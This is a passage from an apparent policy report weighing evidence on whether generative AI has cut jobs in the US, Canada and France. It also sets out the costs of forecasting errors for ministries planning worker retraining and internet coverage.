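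AI probably caused some of the gap, because neither interest rates nor remote work would explain why the gap is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. AI's share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the 19% to nearly all of it.

Even the full gap is small next to the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. The 21-point difference in growth therefore comes to at most 1.2% of the sample's jobs:

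0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012

#### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, a US labour market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds retraining, made a larger claim in November 2026. They estimated that the United States has 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The shortfall of 1.5 million comes from employers hiring fewer people, which matches the payroll evidence.

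The size of the shortfall depends on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, extended the 2015 to 2019 trend instead and found about 3 million jobs missing. That later period leaves out the 2008 recession, so its trend is steeper. The two estimates may also cover slightly different industries.

The timing also weakens the case for AI as the cause. Employment in Levanon's group of white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). ChatGPT came out that month, too late to have caused the turn. The researchers who produced the 1.5 million estimate name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

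RAISE US also has an interest in the result, since a retraining charity benefits from a large estimate, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong. The charity began with more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

#### Canada and France

Evidence from Canada is weaker. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI told Statistics Canada their employment had not changed, though hiring fell sharply in coding-heavy jobs. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in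 highly exposed occupations, but that exposure made little difference to how often workers left or lost their jobs.

Young Canadians have struggled to find work in the past few years, but AI is probably not the main cause. In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) found that teenagers were the worst affected, with unemployment above 20% for those aged 15 to 19. Few teenagers do the office work that chatbots are good at. A Statistics Canada study in November 2026 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

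France looks more like the United States. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

### Which parts of the record to keep

As with the technology of the 2010s, high exposure to newer AI has so far not meant job loss. In the US payroll data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all occupations. Broady and colleagues found that employment from 2019 to 2024 fell by about 1% in the occupations where Copilot was least useful and rose in those where it was most useful. Converting an exposure percentage directly into lost jobs repeats the mistake of the 2010s.

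Projections scaled up from employer surveys deserve the same caution as before. Better AI doesn't make executives better at predicting what their own companies will do, or make employers with 14 million workers more representative of a workforce of 1.2 billion.

The record does not support assuming fixed limits on what AI can do. The limits Frey and Osborne set on automating creative and social work failed within about a decade, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted some mathematical achievements more than 20 years too late. A projection that assumes AI can't do some kind of screen-based work should therefore include a second version that assumes it can. Physical work is a partial exception, since AI has taken longer than expected to fold laundry and drive trucks.

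It is harder to judge how much to allow for slow adoption. Before ChatGPT, employers adopted AI about five years later than they had planned, but recent forecasters underestimated how much work people would do with AI. Adding two or three years to a projected adoption date may now be more reasonable than adding five, though no scored forecast supports that figure.

The old record on job loss would deserve much less weight if a gap like the 19% one appeared among workers in their thirties, who now show almost none, or if layoffs rose in exposed occupations relative to the rest. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues plan to update their main figures every month, so either change should be visible long before 2030.

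### What mistakes would cost

#### A ministry planning training

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which sets out McKinsey's latest US scenario, estimates that about 11 million workers may need to move out of shrinking occupations over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. Suppose retraining costs $10,000 a person, an invented but plausible figure. A government that prepared for 16 million when only 6 million needed help would waste $100 billion. It would also persuade some people to leave jobs that were going to last, as truck driving did.

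Preparing to help 6 million people when 16 million need it would leave 10 million without help. They could not all catch up quickly, because only about one in seven affected workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential such as a licence or certificate.

The ministry can reduce both costs by committing money in stages. It could design courses and agree on credentials now, which is cheap, and pay for large numbers of places only when hiring or layoff figures cross a level set in advance. It should avoid relying on forecasts for single occupations, because their errors are so large.

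New entrants need help more urgently than established workers, because the people affected so far are mostly those whom employers never hired. A programme open only to laid-off workers would miss them, and so would a ministry that watches only the unemployment rate.

#### A ministry planning internet connections

For a ministry in one of the least developed countries (LDCs), the past trend in internet use is a better starting point than any forecast about AI. At the pace of the past decade, the share of people online in the LDCs would rise from 34% in 2025 to about 46% in 2030. The earlier forecasts for 2020 were 2 to 9 points too low, so the ministry should check that its network could serve 55% of people, 9 points above the trend.

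Extending the trend in mobile coverage would take it from 88% in 2025 to 100% in 2030, repeating the mistake in ITU's forecast for 2020. The remaining villages cost more to reach, so a budget based on the recent cost per person will run out early.

If the ministry underestimates demand, networks will be slow and crowded, and AI services will be among the first things people can't use. If it overestimates demand, it will pay for masts that few people use, leaving less money for cheaper phones and for teaching people how to use them. More than half the people in the LDCs live within range of mobile broadband but stay offline, so where a network already exists, the ministry is more likely to overestimate demand than underestimate it.

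The two mistakes also differ in how long they take to fix. An operator can often add capacity to an existing mast within months, so that decision can wait until demand appears. A new mast in a village without electricity or a road may take years, so the ministry has to decide on it before anyone knows which forecast was right.
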